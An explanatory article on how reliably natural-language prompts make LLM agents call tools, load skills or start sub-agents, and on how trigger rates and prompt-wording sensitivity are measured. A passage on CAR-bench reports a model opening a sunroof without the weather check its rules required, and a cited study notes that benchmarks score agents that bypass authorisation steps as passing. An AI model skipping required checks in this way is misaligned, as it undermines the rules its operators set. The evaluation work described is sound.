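# How reliably natural-language prompts trigger tools, skills and sub-agents in language models

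## What happens between a phrase in a prompt and an action?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. On its own, it can answer a question or draft a letter. Developers also connect models to other software so that they can search the web, edit files or run programs, and a model that works through a task this way is called an agent. Developers and users steer agents mostly in ordinary language. A developer writes a sentence about when to use a piece of software, or a user asks for something in a chat window, and each expects a particular action to follow. Wording meant to cause such an action is called a trigger phrase. A trigger phrase often works, but it isn't guaranteed to, because the model processes it along with the rest of the text and may not act on it.

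The action can be of three kinds. A tool is a single operation that a developer makes available to the model, such as running a command or fetching a weather forecast. A skill is a file of instructions for one type of task, which the agent can choose to open. A sub-agent is a separate run of a model, with its own context, that receives a written task from the main agent. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced skills in October 2025 and released the format as an open standard two months later, and that several dozen agent products have since adopted it.

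*Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for 20,400 test runs of coding agents. In one test case, the project is a simple web server. Browsers send requests to web servers using a protocol called HTTP. Each request starts with a line naming the page the browser wants, followed by headers, which are lines of further information such as the user's preferred language. This server keeps the first line and discards the headers. The person using the agent points this out and adds, "Make it read the headers sent with each request." The project's files include a skill named "Request header reading". Its three-sentence description gives the subject ("Handles HTTP request headers"), the operation ("Reads and stores each header sent with the request") and the occasion for using it ("Use when a server needs to access header values"). A person who read both the request and the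 description would open the skill at once, but several things have to go right before an agent does.

### The model writes and the harness acts

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." To open a file, for example, the model writes a tool call, a structured piece of output that names a tool and gives its arguments. The software around the model, called the harness, recognises the call, carries out the operation and returns the result to the model as text. The harness also assembles the context, which is everything the model reads before it writes.

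*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, processes a request. Software converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers that stand for pieces of text. The model generates more tokens, and software converts them back into text. If the result is a message to the user, the turn ends. If it contains a tool call, the harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again with the longer text. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds. In Bolin's example, the model calls the `shell` tool and specifies both a command that prints the project's README file and the folder to run it in. The harness runs the command and adds the file's contents to the conversation with the same ID as the call.

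For the header task an agent would probably begin in much the same way, by printing the server's source code.

A model produces a tool call the same way it produces an ordinary sentence, by generating tokens from the same context. Engineers commonly write that the model "decides" to call a tool, which refers to the point where its output becomes a call instead of a sentence. Because software samples the tokens with some randomness, the same input can produce a call on one run and none on the next. Researchers therefore describe a trigger by its trigger rate, the share of repeated runs in which the intended action occurs.

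### What the model reads before it acts

The user's request comes at the end of a long text. In Codex, according to Bolin, that text begins with a system message from OpenAI's servers, followed by definitions of the available tools, OpenAI's instructions for the particular model, a note on permissions, any developer or project instructions, and a few facts about the working folder. Each item has a role, and the roles rank in priority from system through developer and user to assistant, so the same sentence can carry more or less weight depending on the role it is given. Project instructions are usually in a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of every session.

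A tool's definition includes a name, a description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a parameter schema, which lists the named fields the tool accepts. The sample in Anthropic's *Define tools* is a weather tool whose schema has a required location field and an optional unit field, which must be either celsius or fahrenheit. Anthropic's servers paste the definitions into a prompt that begins "In this environment you have access to a set of tools", and software later extracts the model's calls from its output by pattern matching. The description is therefore part of the prompt, and the model has no other information about the tool because it never receives the code behind it.

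Skills and sub-agents take up less room at this stage because the model sees little more than a name and a description for each. The Agent Skills project, which publishes the format, puts the figure at roughly 50 to 100 tokens per skill. Some harnesses also save room on tools. According to Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code by default lists only the names of tools from outside services connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. The model must search for one of these tools before it can read the full schema, so it has to judge from the name alone whether the search is worthwhile.

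The total length of this text depends heavily on the harness. Lee and colleagues sent the prompt "Reply with OK." from an empty project and counted the tokens in the first query. With Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 as the model, Claude Code sent 19,434 tokens, Codex 15,556, OpenCode 7,443 and Pi 2,300 (the last two are open-source harnesses that work with models from any company). With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol the range was wider, from 19,953 in Claude Code to 1,160 in Pi. In Claude Code, the 28-word header request follows a text several hundred times its length, most of which the user never sees. The request is unlikely to have the same effect in all four harnesses, and Lee and colleagues plan to run every test in each of them.

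### Calling a tool, loading a skill, starting a sub-agent

A tool's full definition is either in the model's context or available for it to fetch, and a single call produces the action. If the agent on the header task calls a file-editing tool with the right file and new lines, the server's code changes.

A skill takes at least one more step, because it loads in stages. At the start of a session the model has only the catalogue of skill names and descriptions. If it selects a skill as relevant, it loads the body, which contains the instructions, and can then read any further files the body refers to. Skills load this way so that an agent with twenty of them doesn't need twenty sets of instructions in its context in every conversation. Loading the body is a tool call. In Claude Code and OpenCode the model calls a special skill tool with the skill's name as the argument, while in Codex and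 Pi it reads the skill's file as it would any other.

According to Agent Skills, most harnesses leave the choice of skill to the model's judgement and have no keyword detection, although developers could build a harness in which the word "headers" in a request triggers the skill with "headers" in its description. So in the planned test the agent will have four descriptions to weigh, the header skill's and those of three other skills for testing, code quality and security. The header skill's instructions will stay out of its context unless it requests them. Improving those instructions therefore cannot make the agent more likely to open the skill. Lee and colleagues make this point when explaining why they vary only names and descriptions in that part of their design.

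Starting a sub-agent is also a tool call, but its main argument is prose. The main agent, called the orchestrator in this role, picks a sub-agent by its description and writes a message setting out the task. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the sub-agent normally starts with a fresh context that contains its own system prompt, the orchestrator's message and usually the project instruction files, but none of the earlier conversation. (Claude Code also has a variant, the fork, that inherits the conversation.) Suppose the owner of the web server had defined a sub-agent for server work. The user's 28 words would not automatically reach it. It would get whatever the orchestrator wrote, perhaps "add header support to the server", and if that message left out that the present code discards the headers, the sub-agent would have to find that out itself. When it finishes, the sub-agent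 returns a summary, so the orchestrator does not see the full record of the work.

### Four points at which the chain can break

According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the model by default decides on each turn whether to call a tool or respond directly. A capable coding model knows how to parse headers, so it can edit the server with its ordinary tools, do the job well and never open the skill. This is a missed trigger, meaning that the intended action did not occur, and it can't be detected from the finished code. Lee and colleagues therefore insist on checking the record of tool calls rather than the outcome of the task. A false trigger is an action that occurs when it should not.

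**Choosing which tool, skill or sub-agent.** The model can fail here by acting but picking the wrong one. The header skill is easy to pick out because the three alternatives deal with other kinds of work. The choice is much harder when a project has several skills for web requests, or descriptions as vague as "Handles releases", which *Authoring Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026) gives as an example of bad practice.

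**Filling in the arguments or the task.** A parameter schema constrains the form of a call far better than its content. For example, requiring a file path to be text does not rule out a path to the wrong file. Models also invent values. The Agent Skills project advises developers to restrict the skill tool's argument to a fixed list of existing skill names, so that a model cannot request a skill that does not exist. A sub-agent's task cannot be restricted to a list because the orchestrator writes it as free text, and the sub-agent's instructions will lack anything the orchestrator leaves out.

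**Following what was loaded.** The body of a skill enters the context as text, and the model may not follow it. According to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, if a skill seems to lose its influence after the first response, the text is usually still there and the model is choosing other approaches. Occasionally the text is lost because the conversation has outgrown the context. Claude Code then replaces the conversation with a summary and re-attaches the skills in use, starting with the most recent, but keeps only the first 5,000 tokens of each and 25,000 in total. A sub-agent can also disregard part of a good task message.

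Small failure rates at these points compound. If each step succeeds 95 times in 100, given that the earlier ones did, the whole chain succeeds about 81 times in 100. Tasks that need several skills fare worse. Lee and colleagues calculate that if four skills each have an independent 60% chance of loading, all four load in about 13% of runs. These calculations assume no second chances, but agents do get some. An agent can open a skill on its tenth step that it passed over on its first. A failed call also returns an error message that the model can use to correct the call, but a skill that the agent never opens produces no such message.

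### Who decides: the model or the software

In an ordinary program these gaps hardly exist. If a programmer writes a line that calls a function `readHeaders`, the function runs every time the program reaches that line, with exactly the arguments given there. A misspelt name causes an error, often before the program starts. Anthropic encourages developers to think of tool use in these terms, as a contract that makes the model behave more like a function, but acknowledges that the model chooses what to call. Destefanis emphasizes that a programming language matches a call to a function by fixed rules, and that a type checker catches many mistakes before the program runs, whereas a model selects a skill with some probability and no checker confirms that the choice was right.

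Once the model has written a well-formed tool call, the harness handles it much as a computer handles a function call. The comparison is a poor guide to the earlier steps, where the wording of a prompt has its effect.

A developer therefore needs to know whether the model or the software makes the decision. The header request is a model-decided trigger, meaning the model reads it and may or may not open the skill. This is still true if the user names the skill, as in "use the request header reading skill". Similarly, Anthropic says that when a user names a sub-agent in plain words, Claude still decides whether to delegate, although it typically does. An enforced trigger is a command, setting or rule that software carries out regardless of what the model would have chosen. For example, in many harnesses a user can type a slash and the skill's name, such as `/request-header-reading`. The harness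 intercepts the command, finds the skill's file and places the instructions in the context.

A slash command looks much like an ordinary phrase in a prompt, but it determines whether a skill loads and which one. It doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the skill's instructions, because they still reach the model as text. Other enforced triggers, such as the hooks that Claude Code runs at fixed moments in a session, can perform the action directly.

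## How can the reliability of a trigger be measured?

An enforced trigger is guaranteed to fire, so only a model-decided trigger needs its reliability measured as a rate. It is hard to know what to count and how many runs are enough. Most agent evaluations count finished tasks, which can be a very misleading measure of a trigger's reliability.

### Why a finished task proves little

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests models as voice assistants in a simulated car. In one example run, the user asks the assistant to open the sunroof halfway. The assistant's instructions require it to check the weather before opening the sunroof and to ask for confirmation if it is raining. The model looks up the positions of the sunroof and sunshade, opens both and reports success. The car ends up in the right state, but the model never called the weather tool, so the rule failed as a trigger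 phrase for that call. The run fails because CAR-bench checks whether the model made the required calls and followed the assistant's rules, as well as the car's final state.

An evaluation that checks only the outcome would have passed this run. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this a dangerous blind spot in current benchmarks, which give an agent that bypasses an authorisation step the same score as one that follows every step. Accuracy scores can also change little when skill selection gets much worse. One experiment in *SkillSeam* (2026) replaced skill descriptions that stated a yes-or-no condition for use with bland ones. Across 32 tasks, conflicts over which skill to use rose from 3 to 30, and the agent loaded 3.7 times as much skill text, but accuracy fell by only 3.1 percentage points, the equivalent of one task.

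The agent's final message is also weak evidence. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran identical tasks repeatedly and found that fewer than 5% of the final messages matched word for word, even when the tool calls were the same. A test that searches the message for an expected phrase could therefore reject correct runs.

Evidence that a trigger fired has to come from the execution trace, which is the harness's record of every tool call and result. Researchers must still define what counts as an invocation. Lee and colleagues count a skill as invoked when a tool call returns the contents of its file to the agent or to a sub-agent. A partial read counts, a call that returns an error does not, and repeated reads of one skill count once. They keep the models' reasoning summaries for later inspection but do not use them to decide outcomes.

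Researchers summarise traces in several ways. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) uses loaded-skill recall, the share of relevant skills that the agent opened, and the zero-load rate, the share of runs in which it opened none. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) records call frequency for each wording of a prompt. This measure is simpler, since it counts episodes with at least one call and ignores whether the call was appropriate. *SkillAxe* (2026) takes less computation. It scores a skill's description by converting its phrases into vectors and measuring the distance between those about when to use the skill and those about when not to. This may help an author spot a muddled description, but it can't measure a trigger rate because it doesn't run an agent.

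### The Agent Skills test procedure

Agent Skills' *Optimizing skill descriptions* describes a test that a skill's author can run with a short script. The author writes about 20 realistic requests and labels each one by whether it should trigger the skill, with eight to ten of each kind. An agent with the skill installed runs each request three times, and the trigger rate is the share of those runs in which the skill opens. To pass, a request that should trigger the skill needs a rate above 0.5, and one that should not needs a rate below 0.5.

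The test needs both requests that should trigger the skill and requests that should not, because a description that is too narrow causes missed triggers and one that is too broad causes false triggers. A skill described as "use this for everything" would score very well if it were tested only on requests that should trigger it.

Negative requests are informative only if they might plausibly open the skill. A question about the weather tests nothing about a skill that analyses CSV files, a common format for tables. Agent Skills recommends near-misses, which share vocabulary or subject matter with the skill but need something else. One of its examples is a request for a script that reads a CSV file and uploads each row to a database. For the header skill on the web server, a near-miss might be "explain what HTTP headers are for". The positive requests should include formal, casual and misspelt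 ones, and some that describe the need without naming the subject.

These tests depend on which prompts their author thinks of. agent-exam's *Trigger evals*, the documentation for a testing framework, warns that twenty prompts from one person tend to look alike, so a description can pass because it matches that person's style. It recommends taking requests from real sessions and support tickets. The framework also saves money by stopping each run once the agent's choice seems clear. On a request that should not trigger the skill, it may stop when the agent calls an ordinary tool, and so record a pass even if the agent would have wrongly opened the skill ten steps later.

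After the first test, the author revises the description and tests again. Repeated revision can produce a description that fits the 20 test requests and little else, so the author splits them at the start, with about 60% for tuning and 40% for validation. Only failures among the tuning requests may guide the revisions. Agent Skills also advises against copying keywords from failed requests into the description, and suggests looking for the general idea behind them instead. After about five rounds, the author keeps the version with the highest validation score, which may not be the last one, and tries it on five to ten new requests.

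Anthropic has automated this loop in a tool called skill-creator. *Improving skill-creator* reports that the tool improved triggering on five of six public skills for creating documents. The announcement doesn't give trigger rates before or after the revisions, and six skills is a small sample. If the revisions had no effect and each skill were equally likely to do slightly better or worse on a retest, at least five would improve about 11% of the time. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish how much the loop helps.

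### What three runs can show

With three runs, a trigger rate above 0.5 means that the skill opened at least twice. If it opens with probability *p* on each run, independently of the others, a should-trigger request passes with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

The first term is the probability of exactly two successes, which can occur in three orders, and the second is the probability of three. For *p* = 0.6 the sum is 0.432 + 0.216 = 0.648, so a skill that fails to trigger in four runs out of ten passes about two times in three. For *p* = 0.9 the sum is 0.972, so a skill that misses one run in ten almost always passes. Even a skill that triggers only 40% of the time, which ought to fail, passes with probability 0.352.

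More runs would solve only part of this problem. With 60 runs per request, a skill with a true trigger rate of 0.6 would clear the 0.5 threshold more than 90% of the time, so the larger test would be more likely to pass a skill that misses four runs in ten. A developer who needs the skill to trigger in nine runs out of ten also has to raise the threshold.

Small samples also distort the choice between descriptions. Suppose that five versions are equally good, and that the agent chooses correctly on 60% of runs for every request with each one. Each version would pass 5.2 of eight validation requests on average. The author keeps the version with the highest score, which averages about 6.7. The apparent improvement is due to chance, which is a good reason to follow the guide's advice and finish by testing the chosen version on new requests.

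Agent Skills presents three runs per request as a reasonable starting point, and that is enough to catch a description that almost never works. Pooling the runs across requests is more informative than giving each request a separate pass or fail. Ten should-trigger requests with three runs each make 30 runs, which give an overall trigger rate with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. That is still too coarse to tell 85% from 90%.

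### The Skill Roulette design

Lee and colleagues plan far more runs for their study *Skill Roulette*, 20,400 in total. The study uses four tasks in a small synthetic project, one each for construction (the header request), testing, code quality and security. Each task has a matching skill. Each of the four harnesses runs with both Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, making eight configurations. In each configuration, the agent attempts every task 60 times under standard conditions, called the Baseline, and 10 times under each experimental variation. The total also includes 240 runs to check whether the tasks and skills are fit to use.

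The admission rule requires the agent, in Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, to open the right skill in all 60 admission runs for each task. An unbroken series of this length is meant to rule out a trigger rate of 95% or less. A skill with a rate of exactly 0.95 opens *n* times in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when *n* = ln(0.05)/ln(0.95), or about 58.4, so 59 runs would be enough, and 60 is a round number above that. At 60 runs the probability is 4.6%.

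Even a good skill can fail this rule, since one that opens 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of getting through 60 runs without a miss. Lee and colleagues revise the tasks and skills until they pass, and each new attempt gives a weaker skill another chance to pass by luck. The separate Baseline runs provide a fresh measurement. But only the configuration of Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 has to pass, so the final wording may suit it better than the other seven, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this could favour it in comparisons.

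The study tests nine hypotheses, each about one influence on the agent's behaviour. The table's last column gives the chance that a single comparison would detect a true difference of 25 percentage points.

| Influence | What changes | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description | Four levels of detail for each, in all 16 pairings | 53% |
| Competing skills | Near-duplicates of the skill replace the unrelated ones | 18% |
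| Conflicting metadata | The name fits one kind of task and the description another | 53% |
| Number of skills | The project has 1, 6, 14 or 140 skills | 53% |
| Discouragement | Text in one of five places discourages skill use, contradicts the task or does both | 53% |
| Encouragement | Instructions range from "Use skills where relevant" to naming the skill, which may be absent | 18% |
| Framing of the request | Five edits, such as adding urgency or an unrelated job | 18% |
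| Combined tasks | One request contains all four tasks | 91% |
| Unrequested actions | A skill for running tests or updating documentation is present or absent, though the task asks for neither | 34% |

Each comparison is between two counts, for example 60 invocations in 60 Baseline runs and 8 in 10 with a vaguer description. Lee and colleagues use Boschloo's exact test, which gives the probability of a result at least this extreme if the two conditions really had the same rate. It ranks how extreme the possible results are using an older method, Fisher's exact test. Because the shared rate is unknown, the test calculates the probability for every possible rate and uses the largest. The test remains valid for samples as small as ten, unlike common approximations based on the bell curve.

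However, ten runs are not very informative, whichever test is used. A result of 8 in 10 does differ significantly from 60 in 60, but when both conditions have only 10 runs, their rates must be at least 40 points apart for the difference to be significant. If adding urgency to a request cut the trigger rate from nine runs in ten to six, the study would not find a significant effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 25-point difference, it would need 24 runs per condition where the reference rate is near 95%, and 60 where it is near 50%. Lee and colleagues chose breadth over precision and say that a non-significant result will not show that an influence has no effect.

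With so many comparisons, some will look significant by chance. Lee and colleagues therefore count a hypothesis as supported, for a given task and configuration, only if several comparisons are significant. For names and descriptions, the minimum is 3 of 15. They set these minimums so that chance alone would meet each one at most 5% of the time. Most hypotheses are tested on 32 combinations of task and configuration. For names and descriptions, chance should produce about 1.5 supporting results among those 32, so two or three would be little evidence of a real effect.

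As of early December 2026, only the study's protocol has been published, on 3 November. It estimates from a pilot of 24 sessions that the full study will cost just under $2,000, but it reports no invocation rates. Fixing the hypotheses and tests in advance will make it harder to overstate the results. The results will still come from one small artificial project with one task of each kind, and Lee and colleagues do not expect the rates to carry over to established codebases.

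### Success in every run

Someone who relies on a trigger every day may care less about its average success rate than about whether it ever fails. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k, the probability that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. An older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one does. If *c* of *n* attempts succeeded, the estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n*. With 6 successes in 10 attempts and *k* = 3, pass^3 is 20/120, or 17%, while pass@3 is 97%. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that many studies report only the success rate for one attempt, and too often estimate it from a single run.

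Kirmayr and colleagues gave every model three attempts at each task. On ambiguous or incomplete requests, GPT-5 succeeded at least once on 68% of tasks and all three times on 36%. It checked the weather before opening the sunroof in some trials but not in others, so it could follow the rule but didn't do so reliably. Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, tested the newer Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 hidden CAR-bench tasks, with software that checked each proposed action. The model succeeded at least once on 80% of tasks and all three times on 53%. Both models are now behind the frontier, so these figures are better evidence of what the measure can show than of how current agents perform.

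Calculating pass^k by multiplying the average success rate by itself can give a very inaccurate result. In the test by Bouchekir and colleagues, a single attempt succeeded 66.7% of the time. Three independent attempts at that rate would all succeed in 30% of cases, but all three succeeded in 53%. Tasks differ in difficulty, and a model that succeeds once on an easy task will probably succeed again. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves more generally that when attempts share some hidden condition and are otherwise independent, the chance that all of them succeed is at least as high as the multiplied estimate.

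The same caution applies to Lee and colleagues' figure of 13% for how often four skills all load when each loads 60% of the time, because it assumes that they load independently. If the agent instead opened every relevant skill in half of all sessions and opened each with probability 0.2 in the other half, each skill would still load 60% of the time, but all four would load in about 50% of sessions. The joint rate could also fall below 13% if opening one skill made the agent less likely to open another. The combined-task condition in Skill Roulette will measure the joint rate directly.

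All-of-k scores also magnify errors in the test itself. In CAR-bench, a language model plays the user and sometimes makes mistakes. Kirmayr and colleagues inspected five rounds of GPT-5's attempts at the standard tasks and found such mistakes in only 2.4% of trials. These mistakes still lowered the share of tasks with five successes out of five by 6 percentage points, because one failed trial fails the whole task.

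A different approach compares runs with each other instead of with a correct answer. Yagubyan gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and sending an email, and ran each task ten times per model, for a total of 1,140 runs. Tool sequence similarity compares the order of tool names in two runs by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sequence and subtracting the result from 1. If one run on the web server reads a file, opens the header skill and edits the code, and another skips the skill, the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Argument consistency is the share of argument values that two runs have in common at each step.

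Sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency 0.69, so the models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, were more consistent in which tools they called than in the arguments they passed. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. Groups of runs with a similarity of 0.90 or more were correct 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the rest. Argument consistency had no significant relationship with correctness. Yagubyan concludes that sequence similarity can be used as a proxy for reliability when there are no labelled answers. But the correctness scoring checked whether the agent had called the required tools, so some of the relationship between similarity and correctness results from the scoring method.

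Consistency can also be a poor substitute for a trigger rate. An agent that ignores the header skill in all ten runs and otherwise works the same way each time has a perfect similarity score. A developer who wants one particular action therefore still has to check for that action, whatever method is used to measure consistency. *Consistency as a Testable Property* by Raj, Orkat and colleagues (2026), which Lee and colleagues cite, covers statistical methods for evaluating agent reliability.

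### When the right choice is not to call

Tests of tool calling also use near-misses. For *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) wrote 3,652 questions to which a model can respond by answering directly, calling a tool, asking for missing information or saying that it can't answer. They started from questions with a matching tool and had a language model alter them. Some altered questions stay close to the tool's subject but ask for something it can't provide, such as a student's grades when the tool holds only student records. Others leave out a detail that the tool requires.

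An older test, the Irrelevance section of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, often pairs a question with tools that have nothing to do with it. The small model xLAM 7B scored 79.8% on this test but 42.7% on When2Call. GPT-4 Turbo scored only 35.6% on the older test but 64.3% on When2Call, the best of the three GPT-4 models. The scores aren't on the same scale, because the older test checks only that the model didn't call a tool, while When2Call also requires the right alternative. Still, a developer who used only unrelated requests as negatives would have ranked xLAM 7B above GPT-4 Turbo, the reverse of their order on harder cases.

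For questions that came with no tools, Llama 3.1 8B still chose a tool call 67% of the time and GPT-4o 26%. Both models date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about today's models. A test needs to measure accuracy both when a call is needed and when it isn't, because improving one can lower the other. When Ross and colleagues added their questions to a small model's training data, its accuracy rose from 41.1% to 67.5% on questions with irrelevant tools but fell from 57.9% to 51.7% on questions that needed a call.

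Every question in When2Call requires a tool, so the benchmark can't identify calls the model didn't need to make. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tests for these with tasks at three levels of difficulty. Models can mostly solve the easy tasks without a tool, so calls on those tasks indicate overuse, while the hard tasks are almost impossible without one. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) runs each task three ways: with no tool, with a compulsory tool call, and with the choice left to the model. Comparing the first two runs shows whether the tool helps on that task, and the third shows whether the model calls the tool when it helps.

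Labelling a prompt "should trigger" is partly a judgement about whether the agent needs the skill. Agent Skills notes that an agent may not open a PDF skill when a user says "read this PDF", since its basic tools can do the job. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) describes SkillApt, a method that decides separately whether a skill is relevant and whether it is worth loading. On one benchmark, SkillApt loaded a skill only 31.5% of the time but matched the 83.8% accuracy of a keyword search that always loaded the top result. SkillApt would have looked much worse than the keyword search if judged by activation rate alone.

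## How much does wording change what language models answer?

Researchers measured the effect of wording on plain questions, where the model only has to write an answer, before they measured it on tool calls. Early studies found that trivial changes to a prompt could make the same model look excellent or useless. Later work attributed much of this variation to how researchers had scored the answers. If that also holds for tool calls, developers can worry much less about how they phrase a trigger.

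### Colons and synonyms

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed the layout of prompts without changing the words. Each prompt contained an instruction, one or more solved examples and a new item to classify, with labels such as "Passage" and "Answer" in front of the parts. They varied the punctuation after the labels, the spacing, the capitalization and the numbering of options. For each task they calculated the wording spread, the difference between a model's best and worst scores across equivalent versions of a prompt. With only ten layouts per task, the median spread over 53 tasks was 7.5 percentage points. The largest, for Llama 2 13B, was 76 points.

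In one task, the model reads a short passage and picks which of four kinds of stereotype it concerns. Accuracy was 4.3% when the prompt used the labels "passage:" and "answer:", far below the 25% expected from random guessing. Without the two colons, accuracy was 82.6%.

No layout suited every model. When one layout beat another on Llama 2 7B, it also did so on Llama 2 13B in only 57% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

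Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, changed the words as well. They had a language model paraphrase the instructions for each task, removed the faulty paraphrases by hand, and tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with about 6.5 million test instances in all. A single synonym could change the result. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in an instruction to give a word without a certain letter raised Flan-T5-XL's success rate from 19% to 81%, but lowered that of the smaller Flan-T5-large from 54% to 12%.

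Such swings also changed which model looked best. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first of 11 under one paraphrase and ninth under another. For 15 of the 25 tasks with machine-written paraphrases, Mizrahi and colleagues found at least one pair of paraphrases that produced largely opposite model rankings.

They recommend that a developer who will write one fixed prompt compare models by their best score over all paraphrases, and that someone who can't control the wording use the average. The two scores can differ widely, as on a rhyming task where Vicuna 13B scored 74% with its best paraphrase and 15% on average. Both situations occur in an agent, since the developer can refine the description of a tool or skill but can't control how users word their requests.

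### The case that the scoring is at fault

In the stereotype task, the software counted the option to which the model gave the highest probability, out of four, as its answer. Sclar and colleagues also scored the task by checking whether the text the model wrote began with the right option. On that measure the version with colons did better, by 61.2% to 33.2%, reversing the result from the first method.

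Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that most of the sensitivity found in earlier studies comes from how answers were scored. They object to two common methods. Rigid matching compares the output with a reference answer and penalises correct answers that are phrased differently. For example, if the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", a scorer that counts shared words gives it half marks. Likelihood scoring compares the probabilities the model gives to the answer options and ignores what it would have written. Several of their prompts asked for a sentence such as "The answer is [choice]". A model that follows this instruction would begin with "The", so the probabilities of the options at that point may be a poor guide to its eventual choice. A change of wording can therefore lower the score without making the answer worse.

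To test this, they ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each and scored the results twice, once with the benchmark's conventional method and once with a language model as judge. The judge received the question, the reference answer and the model's response, and decided whether the two answers matched. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B scored between 25% and 90% under conventional likelihood scoring, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 percentage points under likelihood scoring and half a point with the judge, which gave a mean score of 90%.

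The ranking of models also became more stable. Hua and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two templates put the models in the same order, about 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The table gives the average over all pairs of templates. Likelihood scoring was available only for the four open models, so the middle column gives the judge's result for only the models that the conventional method covered.

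| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | not tested |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | not available | not available | 0.81 |

The results on MATH support their explanation particularly well. Its conventional scorer uses algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions, so it accepts a right answer in many forms, and it gave rankings as stable as the judge's. Three students also marked a sample of the answers by hand, and their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's on every benchmark except NarrativeQA, where agreement was moderate. When Hua and colleagues tested the older Llama 2 7B Chat, the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14 points to 2, so the stability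 was not simply a result of using newer models.

The first two columns of figures in the table can be compared fairly, and they show a large but incomplete improvement. The last column looks better partly because it ranks more models. If two neighbouring models swap places, the correlation drops from 1 to 0.80 in a list of four, but only to 0.96 in a list of seven. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the order of the four open models still depended heavily on the template.

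The students' marks also provide evidence that wording matters. The students gave the same verdict under all 12 templates on 73% of the questions, so on the other 27% at least one template changed whether the answer was right. The unchanged share was 68% for MATH, where the templates also came with different worked examples, and only 52% for GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues present these figures as proof of stability, and most verdicts did stay the same when the prompt was reworded. But on ARC-Challenge the template still affected the verdict on 14% of the sampled questions. Gemma 2's average barely moved there because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

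### What later studies add

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the solved examples in a prompt, trying 30 symbols such as commas, hashes and line breaks. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the gap between the best and worst symbols was 18 to 29 points for three small open models, 16 for Llama 3.1 70B and 46 for GPT-4o, which scored 79% with "@" and 33% with "?".

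This result may not rebut Hua and colleagues, because Su and colleagues used the scoring methods under dispute. They scored the open models by likelihood and extracted GPT-4o's answers with a different text pattern after finding that the standard one misread them. Most of the spread in GPT-4o's scores came from two symbols. With the other 28, its score stayed between 61% and 79%. Its score may have collapsed with "?" because it gave wrong answers or because the pattern missed right ones. A judge could have shown which it was.

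In their other experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had to look up a key in a list of pairs, and its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. Using a line break instead of a space raised the correct key's influence on the output, relative to the other keys, by 25%, so the separator affected how the model used its input as well as how it presented the answer. On a test of common sense, adding a line that told Llama 3.1 70B which separator to expect raised its average over all 30 symbols from 52% to 78%.

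Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, directly measured how much of the variation comes from output that scoring software cannot parse. The study put questions from seven benchmarks into five templates that asked for answers in different forms, including plain text, labelled fields and JSON, a standard format for passing data between programs. Four models produced 140,000 answers. For each model and benchmark, Mehta calculated the range across templates in accuracy (the index of the title) and in the share of outputs the software could parse.

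| Model | Average range of accuracy (points) | Average range of parseable output (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76 | 97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55 | 74 |
| Mistral 7B | 22 | 28 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2 | 0.3 |

The JSON template included an instruction not to use markdown, but 85% of Phi-4's outputs began with a code fence, the markdown symbol for a block of code. The software could parse only 2.8% of the outputs, and Mehta counted the rest as wrong, which left accuracy at 0.7%. Across all combinations of model, benchmark and template, accuracy and parseability had a correlation of 0.83, partly because of this scoring rule. Mehta also cut off each output after 24 tokens, which probably lowered accuracy with the template that required reasoning before the answer.

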